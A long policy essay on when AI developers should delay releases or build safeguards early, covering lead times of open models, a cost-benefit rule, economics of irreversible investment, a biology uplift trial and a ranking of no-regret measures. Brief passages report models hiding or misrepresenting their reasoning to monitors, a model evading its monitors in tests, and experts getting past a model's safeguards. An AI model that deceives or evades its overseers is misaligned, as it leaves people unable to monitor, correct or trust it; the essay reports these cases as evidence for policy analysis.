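Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months. AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber skills have ranged from four to seven months.

| Length of the hold | Protection if others take 4 months | Protection if others take 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
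| 12 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 36 months | 4 months | 7 months |

The extra time in a long delay mostly keeps out honest customers. Delaying a model's release for three years to finish a security build would protect the public from misuse for at most seven months. After that, criminals could use another developer's model. The delay would still give some protection against a model that acts on its own, provided that the company also stopped using it internally.

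A company can build a classifier within the lag. Anthropic's final stretch of work in 2025 took under three months. OpenAI took about five months to rebuild its cyber safeguards, which is within the longer estimate of the lag but not the shorter one. Once the classifier works, the company can release the model and rely on the classifier instead of the delay to keep attackers from the capability. Like the delay, the classifier is useful only until an open model of the same ability appears.

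By this estimate, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027. The second range fits with Peter Haigh, who expects abilities like Astra's to reach open models during 2027. These dates are rough because researchers measure the lag on tests, and a model that catches up on a test may still be worse at a long attack on a defended network.

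Withholding a model may also lengthen the time rivals take to catch up, because they learn partly by studying the outputs of the best models and can't do that with a model that only a few vetted partners use. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't closely follow American ones. How much withholding a single model adds is uncertain, since rivals can also learn from other companies' public models.

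If a competitor releases a similarly capable closed model, delaying release may give only a few weeks of protection. By May 2026 GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated takeover, and AISI's experts had taken six hours to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. An attacker could therefore try to get this ability from OpenAI while Anthropic was still holding its own model back.

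Some security specialists think that delaying release no longer offers protection. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, Nick Mo, who runs the security firm Ridge Security Technology, said that open-weight models had similar capabilities and that attackers already used versions with the refusals removed. He is probably wrong about Astra, which did far better than OpenAI's previous model on Irregular's tests, and no open model was known to match it that August. His point is stronger for simpler tasks, such as those involving the flaws in the Amazon report.

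### Preparing defenders in the interval

The months before others catch up are most useful if defenders have the model and attackers don't. A bank, for example, can use it to find and repair flaws in its own systems before criminals find them. A restricted release is therefore better for the public than complete secrecy, at least in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skills.

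Project Glasswing worked this way. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported at the launch of Fable 5 that Anthropic had sent the preview to about 150 organisations, which had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems since April. That averages about 67 each in roughly two months.

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it. An organisation that can repair ten of its 67 flaws a week would finish in seven weeks, well within even the shorter lag. One that can repair only one a week would need more than fifteen months, and attackers would have a comparable open model long before then. TechSpot's figure does not include repairs, but Anthropic knew of repairs for few of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. The speed of repair therefore limits preparation in much of the economy, and an extra month of restricted access adds little if the backlog is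 already long.

Who gets access also matters. Large technology firms and banks are natural partners because they have staff to use the model, while small hospitals and town councils must wait for their suppliers to send fixes. In a post on 7 August, Sam Altman objected to keeping powerful models for "a chosen few" (quoted in Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). Willison accepted Anthropic's restriction as a reasonable trade-off because it gave trusted teams extra time.

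OpenAI's release of Astra was similar to Anthropic's arrangement. OpenAI offered the model widely but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same split in November, with Mythos for vetted users and Fable for everyone else. Splitting access lets a company sell the ordinary skills while it withholds the dangerous one, which greatly reduces the cost of a delay. The split depends on classifiers that can tell the two kinds of skill apart, so it can't start until a version of the missing safeguard exists.

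Defenders against biological weapons can't use the interval in a similar way. They can't repair human bodies in advance, and vaccines and stockpiles take much longer than seven months to prepare at scale. Delaying the release of a model that could help make a biological weapon therefore mostly postpones the danger, unless governments use the time to strengthen defences they had already begun to build.

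### What waiting costs

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, he said that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His four-month count includes the time before the April announcement. Even a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead.

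OpenAI's stricter rules for research environments caused significant engineering costs and delays, and many tasks were still on hold in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covered. OpenAI will keep paying for the monitoring after the pause ends, so a delay doesn't avoid that cost.

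In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished its first Claude chatbot but held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off the race that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had hoped to avoid. The delay gave the world about three more months to prepare, but Anthropic could not make its rivals use that time. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* said in 2024 that the decision had probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

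Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the November delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major share index, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. Still, a well-explained delay may cost a company less than its executives fear.

### Competitors who don't wait, and the dropped pledge

Other companies can undo much of the benefit of a delay by carrying on. When OpenAI announced in August that it had slowed down, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and President Trump called worries about the danger to humanity a "hoax".

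OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This reasoning is sound only when the same danger is already freely available, because withholding another model with that danger then protects almost nobody. However, the company itself judges whether this is the case, and it earns more if it decides that it is.

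Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause until it had safeguards to match a model's capabilities. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has said that such leads are rare and last only a few months. The remaining commitment is therefore least likely to apply in a close race, when companies are under more pressure to skip safeguards.

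Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. This suggests that a careful company may pause without a pledge, but the old rule could have required a longer pause. It required Anthropic to wait until the safeguard was ready, even if that took years. Anthropic instead chose a pause of at least six weeks, to be extended if it was not satisfied by January. If the safeguard had needed sixteen months, nothing would have obliged Anthropic to wait that long.

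At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), though agreement might be hard to reach. A joint pause would remove the commercial penalty of pausing among those who joined, but it would do little about open-weight developers abroad unless they took part.

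OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time and had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that can't serve its existing customers loses less by postponing a release, so it is hard for outsiders to tell why it paused.

### Critics who see self-interest, and critics who see too little restraint

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn anything from Anthropic's November announcement, because they never saw the original training date and won't see when training starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It also kept releasing products on time. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

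The best evidence that the delay was real, reported in the same blog, is Anthropic's share prospectus. The company told investors in the 26 October filing that it had postponed pre-training of a new model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the pause, but the filing doesn't show whether six weeks was enough. Amodei says that staff from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic. They may be able to check future delays by confirming when training starts and what the company finished beforehand.

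Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint, that Anthropic is still racing. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the leading companies' safety standards are still badly inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the race. Events in 2026 give his view some support, since companies postponed particular runs and releases by weeks or a few months and then continued with stronger models.

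*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said unreleased models were becoming so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Researchers described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first. The sources are anonymous and may not represent most staff, but OpenAI's own finding that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors makes part of their account credible.

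The lead-time formula can't address these worries. A company can schedule a delay around a classifier or an encrypted cluster because it knows roughly how long each takes to build. Nobody knows how long it will take to make a model reliably safe when it is more capable than its overseers, or whether current methods can do it, so a promise to wait until that safeguard is ready has no foreseeable end.

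Employees have therefore debated permanently keeping the strongest models internal and selling only products built with them. This would prevent outsiders from using the models directly, but the company would still run them, and someone could still steal the weights. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Other employees want to stop training new models altogether, which would prevent these dangers from models not yet built.

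Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out it was wrong, or why it would then stop.

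## The cost of preparing for capabilities that never appear

A developer can hold back a release if a classifier isn't ready, but this doesn't protect the model's weights from theft. Developers therefore have to start the slowest safeguards before they know whether they will need them, and some of the money they spend will go toward dangers that never appear. Early obligations are justified only if the harm they prevent is greater than this waste.

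### The decision rule

A developer should prepare now if

p × H > C × (1 − s).

Here p is the chance that the capability arrives before a safeguard started later could be finished, and H is the harm that starting now would avert in that case. C is the cost of the safeguard, and s is the share of that cost spent on work that would be useful even if the capability never appears.

Lead time affects the rule through p. If a safeguard takes three weeks to build, the developer can start when the danger appears, so p is close to zero. If it takes three years, p can be high even though the capability is no more likely to appear. H is much smaller than the total damage the capability could do, because it includes only damage from the extra unprotected months, weighted by the chance that someone attacks during them and the chance that the safeguard would stop the attack.

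The following numbers are invented. A developer is considering a security build that costs $1 billion and takes 24 months. It sees a 30 percent chance that one of its models will have the dangerous capability 18 months from now, and thinks that otherwise the capability will never appear. A study due in 12 months will determine which is the case. The build finishes in month 24 if the developer starts now and in month 36 if it waits for the study. If the capability appears, starting now avoids 12 months without protection. At $250 million of expected harm per month, H is $3 billion.

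The left side of the rule is then $900 million. If 40 percent of the cost pays off anyway, the right side is $600 million, so the developer should start. The table gives the net gain or loss from starting now, in millions of dollars, for other values of p and s.

| Chance p | s = 0 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −700 | −300 | +100 |
| 20% | −400 | 0 | +400 |
| 30% | −100 | +300 | +700 |
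| 50% | +500 | +900 | +1,300 |

With no side benefits, the developer needs a p of at least 33 percent. If 80 percent of the spending would be useful anyway, 7 percent is enough. The developer can estimate s much more easily than p, because a security team can list which controls would also keep out ordinary criminals, while p is a forecast about models that don't exist yet. Two managers who put p at 10 and 50 percent would disagree about whether to prepare in the cases shown in the first two columns, but both would prepare in the third.

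The rule slightly favors waiting because it leaves out what a company that waits may have to pay later. In the example, the study has a 30 percent chance of confirming the danger, in which case the company spends the money anyway. The expected waste from starting now is therefore only 70 percent of the $600 million, or $420 million. A company that is certain the capability will come eventually saves little more than interest by waiting.

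The answer also depends on whose harm is included in H. If the developer would bear only a fifth of the damage itself, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own H is $600 million and p × H is $180 million. The developer would wait, although the public would be better off if it started. This is a good reason for governments to require preparation instead of relying on companies' judgement.

A very large H causes a different problem. If H is $1 trillion, a p of 0.06 percent justifies the build, but nobody can tell that probability from 0.006 percent. The rule is therefore most useful when H is moderate or s is high. For extreme harms, it mainly shows how much the case for building depends on a guess about p.

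### What waiting is worth

A developer that builds a secure site cannot get all its money back if the capability never comes. When spending can't be undone, waiting has value because the developer may learn that it doesn't need to spend the money.

Yet the best-known early result on this subject favours caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that its owner could develop but never restore. A planner who ignores what people may later learn about the land's value will undervalue keeping it wild. Economists call the omitted value quasi-option value. In the land example the irreversible act is the damage, so anyone who cites the result as a reason to delay a safeguard has to show that the spending is harder to undo than the harm.

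Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, extended the idea to cases where doing nothing is the irreversible step. Their example was a polluted lake. If a town controls its sewage and later learns that the lake was never in danger, it can stop treating the sewage. If it waits and the trout die out, another species may take their place and the trout may never return. Fisher and Hanemann correct the ordinary comparison of costs and benefits by adding

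V = I(act now) − I(wait),

where I is the value of later information after each choice. When V is positive, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting now.

The sign of V differs between safeguards. For a misuse classifier, V is small, because a developer that has installed one can switch it off after good news, and a developer that hasn't can hold back the release after bad news while it builds one. For an expensive secure site, good news is worth little once the developer has spent the money, which favours waiting. But bad news is also worth little if a thief already has the weights, which favours acting. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes the same conflict in pollution policy, where the sunk cost of a policy favours a later or weaker one and irreversible damage favours an earlier or stronger one.

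### Why a long construction time changes the answer

The usual advice to wait when the future is uncertain assumes that a company can build quickly once it decides to. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) drops that assumption. It models a firm, like an electricity company, that has to decide when to add capacity without knowing how fast demand will grow. Both idle capacity and shortages cost the firm money.

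When construction took one year, more uncertainty made the company wait longer, which is the standard result. When construction took eight years, uncertainty mattered much less, and for plausible figures it made the company start slightly earlier and build smaller plants. A company that can build in a year can watch demand and respond, but one that needs eight years has to decide long before it can see the demand, and may face years of shortage if it waits for proof.

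Bar-Ilan and Strange reached a similar result about timing in 1996. Maoz reworked their model in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (2008) and found that, when the lag is long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment but a great deal discourages it. The range in which uncertainty speeds up investment widens as the lag grows.

In these models, a long lead time removes most of the reason to delay but adds only a weak reason to hurry. The comparison with AI safeguards is imperfect, because the electricity company expects demand to grow and will almost certainly use its plant. The comparison fits cyber better, since measured ability there has risen steadily for years. It is a worse guide to a capability that may never arrive, because a safeguard against that might never be used.

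### Building in stages

Spending on preparation can usually be staged. Since Majd and Pindyck in 1987, economists have treated a long project as a chain of options, in which paying for one stage lets the builder continue to the next or stop if the news is bad.

Suppose that in the invented example the slow items (site selection, design, permits and a place in the queue for chips) take the first 12 months and cost $150 million, and the remaining work takes another 12 months and costs $850 million. The developer can start the slow items now and decide about the rest once the study's results are in. The table is in millions of dollars and assumes no side benefits.

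| Plan | Expected spending | Safeguard ready | Expected harm before then | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 1,000 | Month 24 | 450 | 1,450 |
| Wait for the study | 300 | Month 36 | 1,350 | 1,650 |
| Slow items now, the rest after the study | 405 | Month 24 | 450 | 855 |

The staged plan finishes as early as the full build for about 40 percent of the expected spending. It costs $105 million more than waiting on average, because there is a 70 percent chance of wasting the first $150 million. This extra spending is worthwhile if an unprotected month does more than $29 million of harm, while building everything now beats waiting only if a month does more than $194 million of harm. Staging therefore makes early preparation sensible over a much wider range of estimates of the danger.

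The advantage depends on the slow items being cheap, as design, permits and feasibility studies usually are. Building a full-scale secure centre is slow and expensive, which is a reason to begin with small pilot sites, as Nevo proposed. A developer also has to pay to keep a half-finished project ready, and chips it orders early may be out of date by the time it needs them.

The study also has to finish on time. If it is six months late, the staged build finishes in month 30 and the total rises to $1,305 million, still below the cost of building everything at once. If the study never gives a clear answer, the developer must make the original decision with less time left, so a staged plan should set a date by which the developer will decide using whatever evidence it has.

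### What precaution costs in practice

No developer has published the full cost of its safeguards. The available figures cover only parts of it and mix one-off spending with ongoing costs.

| Cost | Best figure | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5.2% of Anthropic's employees in security or related jobs in May 2025 | Many would be there without ASL-3 |
| Computing for classifiers | About 24% extra at first, probably under 1% in the design of January 2026 | Depends on the price of the first version staying the same |
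| Computing for monitoring agents | About 20% of the activity covered, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own estimate |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.05% of traffic in Anthropic's successor system | Measured over one month |
| Refusals of biology questions | 17.9% of a graduate-level test set, rising to 21.5% after a repair | A small field, and an earlier classifier |
| Slower research | No total, though many OpenAI tasks were still on hold in mid-August 2026 | Hard to separate from the incident that caused it |

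Classifiers have come to need less computing power, which suggests that an estimate of C made before anyone has tried to build the safeguard may be too high. This may not hold for buildings, since construction estimates tend to rise.

Refusals affect some users much more than others. At a rate of 0.05 percent, one request in 2,000 fails, and most customers would never notice. A biologist would face more refusals, because the classifier wrongly blocked about a fifth of the graduate-level questions in Anthropic's test. A refusal may delay a scientist by ten minutes or lead them to abandon a line of work, and nobody has counted how often either happens.

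Anthropic tried to reduce this burden by exempting trusted customers from some of the classifier's blocks. To qualify, an organisation needed an established relationship with the company, basic security, a record of following its usage policy, and proof that it was legitimate. A large university or drug company can easily meet these conditions, but a new biotechnology firm or an independent researcher may not. Precaution therefore gives some advantage to established institutions among users as well as developers.

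Fixed costs favour large developers. A compliance programme that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but half the budget of one that spends $20 million. Revenue thresholds such as California's $500 million spare small firms the heaviest duties, but they don't help a laboratory that spends as much as a large firm before its revenue catches up. The thresholds also leave out harms that can't be measured in dollars, such as the loss of public trust after a false alarm.

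### Testing the rule on biology

When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was preparing for a capability that might not exist. Anthropic knew that the model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers had reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

The company gave two reasons for acting without proof. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it wanted to start on the refinements it expected them to need. Refining the protections increases s, because practice with one classifier helps with the next.

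Five weeks after the release, researchers began a large randomised trial of whether AI models help novices do the laboratory work. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Claude Opus 4 series, without safety classifiers.

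The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course in using AI. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the intended product. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

On the main outcome, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is well within chance. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without AI. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, more people with AI than without reached the step. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical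 task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The logs show some reasons for the modest effect. Models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had little chance of noticing. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show the physical technique. AISI had found a much larger benefit, but for writing procedures, which takes different skills from carrying them out.

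### What the trial can and cannot settle

The trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 was dangerous when used by a typical novice in the summer of 2025. The interval in the later analysis excludes an improvement of more than 2.6 times. Some people who had worried about larger effects were wrong. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Estimates of p from similar experts may likewise be too high.

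But the main result is weak evidence, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. Someone who had thought it equally likely that the models doubled the odds or had no effect should lower their belief in a doubling from 50 percent to about 40 percent after hearing only that the trial found no significant difference. For a tripling, which the trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting, the belief should fall from 50 percent to about 22 percent. The completion rate was actually slightly lower with the models than without them, which lowers both figures a little further.

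By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. This trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time. A developer that wants to wait for such evidence should count the expense of collecting it among the drawbacks of waiting.

Hong and colleagues also say their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The average participant attended for about 148 hours, while the attacker in Karnofsky's example has six months, or about 1,000 hours of full-time work. The participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they never joined the steps into one complete project. These simplifications made the work easier for both groups and might hide help that AI could give with the parts left out. Participants also had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and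 developers had replaced the models in the trial before the results came out.

The result also doesn't show whether Anthropic's precaution was a mistake. A decision should be judged on what people knew at the time, and nobody had this trial's results in May 2025. The protections also covered later, stronger models, so the relevant p was the chance that some model would reach the threshold within about a year, which a trial of mid-2025 models can't measure. Anthropic had already done most of the work, so the remaining cost was small, and a high s made it smaller.

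In their first few months, the protections probably prevented little harm from novices, but adopting them was still sensible. The same evidence would not have justified a billion-dollar building whose only purpose was to stop novices from getting help with biology.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025), which surveys research on AI risks for governments, gave this problem its usual name, the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition warns that early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to severe harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took the dilemma as a starting point for state policy.

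Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known sceptics of early action. They regard AI as a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread, and consider numerical estimates of AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. This is an objection to p, because if nobody can estimate it, multiplying it by an enormous H gives an answer that looks precise but has no basis. They prefer measures that make society more resilient however AI develops, which under the rule means choosing a high s.

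The worry about entrenchment has some support in this field. Anthropic could drop its early requirement for security against the most capable states by rewriting its own policy. Lawmakers would need much longer to repeal such a requirement, and firms that had already complied might lobby to keep it because it held back their smaller rivals.

Critics of waiting, including Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, reply that requiring strong proof before regulating can prevent that proof from ever emerging. Companies hold most of the relevant data and have little reason to publish findings that would lead to regulation. These critics want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document models and report incidents. Such rules cost little and become more useful as uncertainty grows, so they pass the decision rule even with a sceptic's estimates.

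The biology trial found less danger than experts had predicted, as a sceptic would expect. But it also supports critics of waiting, because it came too late and had too few successes to settle the matter. If the danger had been real, governments that waited for a clear result would have learned of it from an attack.

Bengio and colleagues mention two kinds of scheme that may ease the dilemma. One triggers specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and the other requires developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The two lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is unclear, as it was for Opus 4.

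Whether to require a safeguard before there is strong evidence that it is needed should depend on its cost. When a safeguard is cheap and removable, as a classifier is, it is reasonable to require it until the developer can show that the model is safe. For a secure site costing billions, an obligation could start with the design, the permits and a pilot, and require the rest only after stronger evidence or by a fixed review date. A rule that lapses at that date unless lawmakers renew it would also be easier to correct, though firms that had already built their sites would not get their money back.

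## Safeguards worth having whichever capability appears

A safeguard needs much less evidence to justify it if its other benefits would cover its cost even if the dangerous capability never appeared. Planners call such a measure "no-regret". In the decision rule, its share s is 1 and the cost side falls to zero, so any chance of the dangerous capability justifies it.

### Where the idea comes from

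The phrase "no regrets" comes from climate politics. On 30 January 1989 James Baker, the US secretary of state, proposed "no regrets" action on global warming, meaning steps worth taking for their other benefits, according to *Jan 30, 1989*, a post on the blog All Our Yesterdays. Hecht and Tirpak's *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* describes how the idea became a principle of American policy in the talks that led to the 1992 climate convention. The United States supported programmes useful in their own right and rejected targets and timetables for cutting emissions, largely because of their projected effect on the economy. The label therefore appealed to people who wanted to act before the science was certain and also to people who wanted to do very little.

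*Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012) studies choices in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely each outcome is, or how much each outcome matters. One example is protecting New Orleans against the strongest hurricanes, which would cost about $20 billion. The estimated benefits range from $0.6 billion to $140 billion under different reasonable assumptions about the discount rate, the effect of climate change on storms and society's dislike of risk. That range is too wide for the city to use in deciding whether to build. Repairing leaking water pipes, by contrast, is almost always a good investment, however rainfall changes.

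### A test with three questions

A safeguard is no-regret in the strict sense if its benefits would exceed its cost even without the feared capability. Such benefits include fewer ordinary thefts and shorter outages.

A safeguard is easier to justify in advance if it protects against several threats. Shalizi and Lecocq argue in *To Mitigate or to Adapt* that uncertainty about where climate damage will fall favours measures that aren't tied to one place. The same reasoning applies when nobody knows which dangerous capability will come first. In the invented example of a $1 billion security build, the developer had to justify $600 million of spending that would be useless without the capability. A single threat with a 10 percent chance of arriving justified only $300 million. With two such threats the build would break even, and three would justify it. This holds even if the threats tend to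 arrive together, because their expected harms still add up, but it assumes that the build works equally well against each of them.

If the owner of a safeguard can reverse it or scale it down, the most they can lose is the cost of installing it and running it until they switch it off. The Canadian report *Degrees of Change* uses the term "low-regret" for options so cheap that it hardly matters if they turn out to be unnecessary. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections reversible by reserving the right to turn them off if it found that a model was below the threshold. Some measures, such as a team of trained specialists, are easy to cut but slow to rebuild, so the owner should also ask how long it would take to restore them.

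A safeguard whose everyday benefits justify it is worth having even if it protects against only one threat. If those benefits aren't enough, the safeguard is worth adopting at a lower probability of danger when it protects against several threats or is easy to reverse.

### Ranking the measures

The table ranks ten measures, giving most weight to firm evidence of everyday benefits, then to the number of threats a measure addresses and how easily its owner can scale it down. The ranking is a judgement, because companies publish very few costs.

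| Rank | Measure | Pays without the feared capability? | Threats it serves | Can its owner scale it down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access control and logging | Yes | Thieves, dishonest staff, misbehaving models | Easily |
| 2 | Patching critical software | Yes | Criminals, states, AI agents | Rarely any reason to |
| 3 | Incident exercises | Probably, and they cost little | Almost all | Easily |
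| 4 | Disease surveillance | Yes | Natural outbreaks, accidents, attacks | Yes, but rebuilding is slow |
| 5 | Monitoring of internal use | Probably | Misbehaving models, insiders, stolen accounts | Easily |
| 6 | Evaluation staff | If they prevent an unnecessary build | Every capability they test for | Yes, but rehiring is slow |
| 7 | Screening of DNA orders | Probably | Biological only | Easily |
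| 8 | Tight limits on outbound data | Uncertain | Mainly theft of weights | Easily |
| 9 | Narrow biological classifier | No | One | Within a day |
| 10 | Air-gapped SL5 site | No | Theft, sabotage, a model's escape | Hardly |

Access control and logging come first because any company with secrets needs them. Two-party approval also leaves fewer routes to the weights for security staff to monitor for intruders. Anthropic strengthened its control over changes to sensitive code as part of the same work. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, some changes need extra reviewers, and Claude helps check routine ones. The company says this does not significantly slow its engineers.

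Logs have no published price, but OpenAI could trace its agent's visit to the Medicare portal only because it had kept records of past runs. However, a large store of customers' conversations creates a new risk of theft. Similarly, Lisa Dilling and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder found that climate measures politicians present as no-regret can unexpectedly increase vulnerability, as CIRES (2015) reported. A company can reduce the risk of theft by keeping its own agents' records for years and customers' conversations for a much shorter time.

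Incident exercises take little staff time. If twenty people spend half a day on an exercise every quarter, the total is 40 working days a year, less than a fifth of one employee's time. FAI recommends written plans for incidents that ordinary companies never face, such as stolen weights, tampered checkpoints and manipulated training data. It also points out that stopping a large training run wastes expensive computing time, which makes the decision harder. An exercise can settle in advance who has the authority to stop a run.

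IFP proposes a much more demanding version, in which American military and intelligence agencies would attack the most important AI systems every quarter. They would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' passwords, and the developer would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly. Commercial testers can't imitate a state's best methods, so these exercises would show how good SL4 or SL5 protection is. They would take far more resources than a half-day meeting, and they depend on agencies that have other work.

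Monitoring of internal use would have ranked lower before 2026, because a company would have been paying to guard against a danger it had not seen. The break-ins that summer showed that the danger is real. Monitors also catch ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. Monitoring takes extra computing power only for the activity it covers, so a company with a small budget can begin with agents that have internet access. Monitoring becomes less useful if models learn to hide their actions, as Astra sometimes did in tests.

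Evaluation staff save the most money when the dangerous capability never appears. In the staged version of the invented example, waiting for a study's results before doing most of the spending saved an expected $595 million compared with building everything at once. A team of fifty evaluators costing $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year. The saving disappears if the company would never have built the safeguard, or if the tests give no clear answer, as happened with biology.

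Limiting outbound data involves two measures. Mapping what normally leaves the network should rank near the top because it helps any security team, as Anthropic found. Tightening the limit mainly protects against one crime and may disrupt research, so it should rank lower.

### Defences outside the developer

Because attackers can steal model weights and open models soon catch up, the public also needs defences that do not depend on the developer's control. Even with a capable model, a cyberattacker still needs software with an unpatched flaw, and a biological attacker still needs biological material and time before anyone notices the outbreak. Patching, screening and disease surveillance make these harder to get, whichever model the attacker uses.

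Patching has the clearest measured benefit. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which did not involve AI, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the health department later estimated the cost at £92 million. Installing the fix would have taken staff time and caused some interruptions. Patching can also go wrong, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Organisations therefore need to install updates routinely and have staff who can test them quickly and undo them.

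Disease surveillance includes testing patients, sequencing samples and looking for pathogens in sewage. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the health service offered extra vaccine doses to children aged one to nine before anyone there had developed paralysis. The same laboratories would help detect a deliberate attack. They can't prevent the first infections, and they need months of ordinary data to recognise an unusual result, so a government has to build the system in advance.

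Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Such screening would be useful even without AI, because skilled people can already misuse ordered DNA. In 2017 it became public that Canadian researchers had rebuilt horsepox, a smallpox relative thought to be extinct, from commercially bought DNA. Several large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily. A buyer can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so a legal duty covering all suppliers would add protection. The main running cost is paying specialists to check suspicious orders, most of which are legitimate. Screening ranks below surveillance because it does nothing about natural disease.

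These defences have their own lead times. IFP notes that defenders usually adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, because they need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they change critical systems. The open-source maintainers faced a similar difficulty with their backlog of flaws reported by Anthropic. If-then commitments don't solve this problem, because they commit a developer to its own protections but make nobody responsible for a hospital's old computers. Governments would have to start the work of securing such systems, though developers could pay for some of it.

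### Measures that depend on one threat

A narrow biological classifier has almost no everyday benefit, and its false alarms burden legitimate biologists, but the developer can switch it off. The system around it is more useful than the classifier itself, because Anthropic's bug bounty, its searches of past conversations and its vetting of trusted customers could all serve a classifier for another danger. A developer that is unsure which threat will come first could build this shared system early and write the detailed rules once there is evidence of which field the threat will come from.

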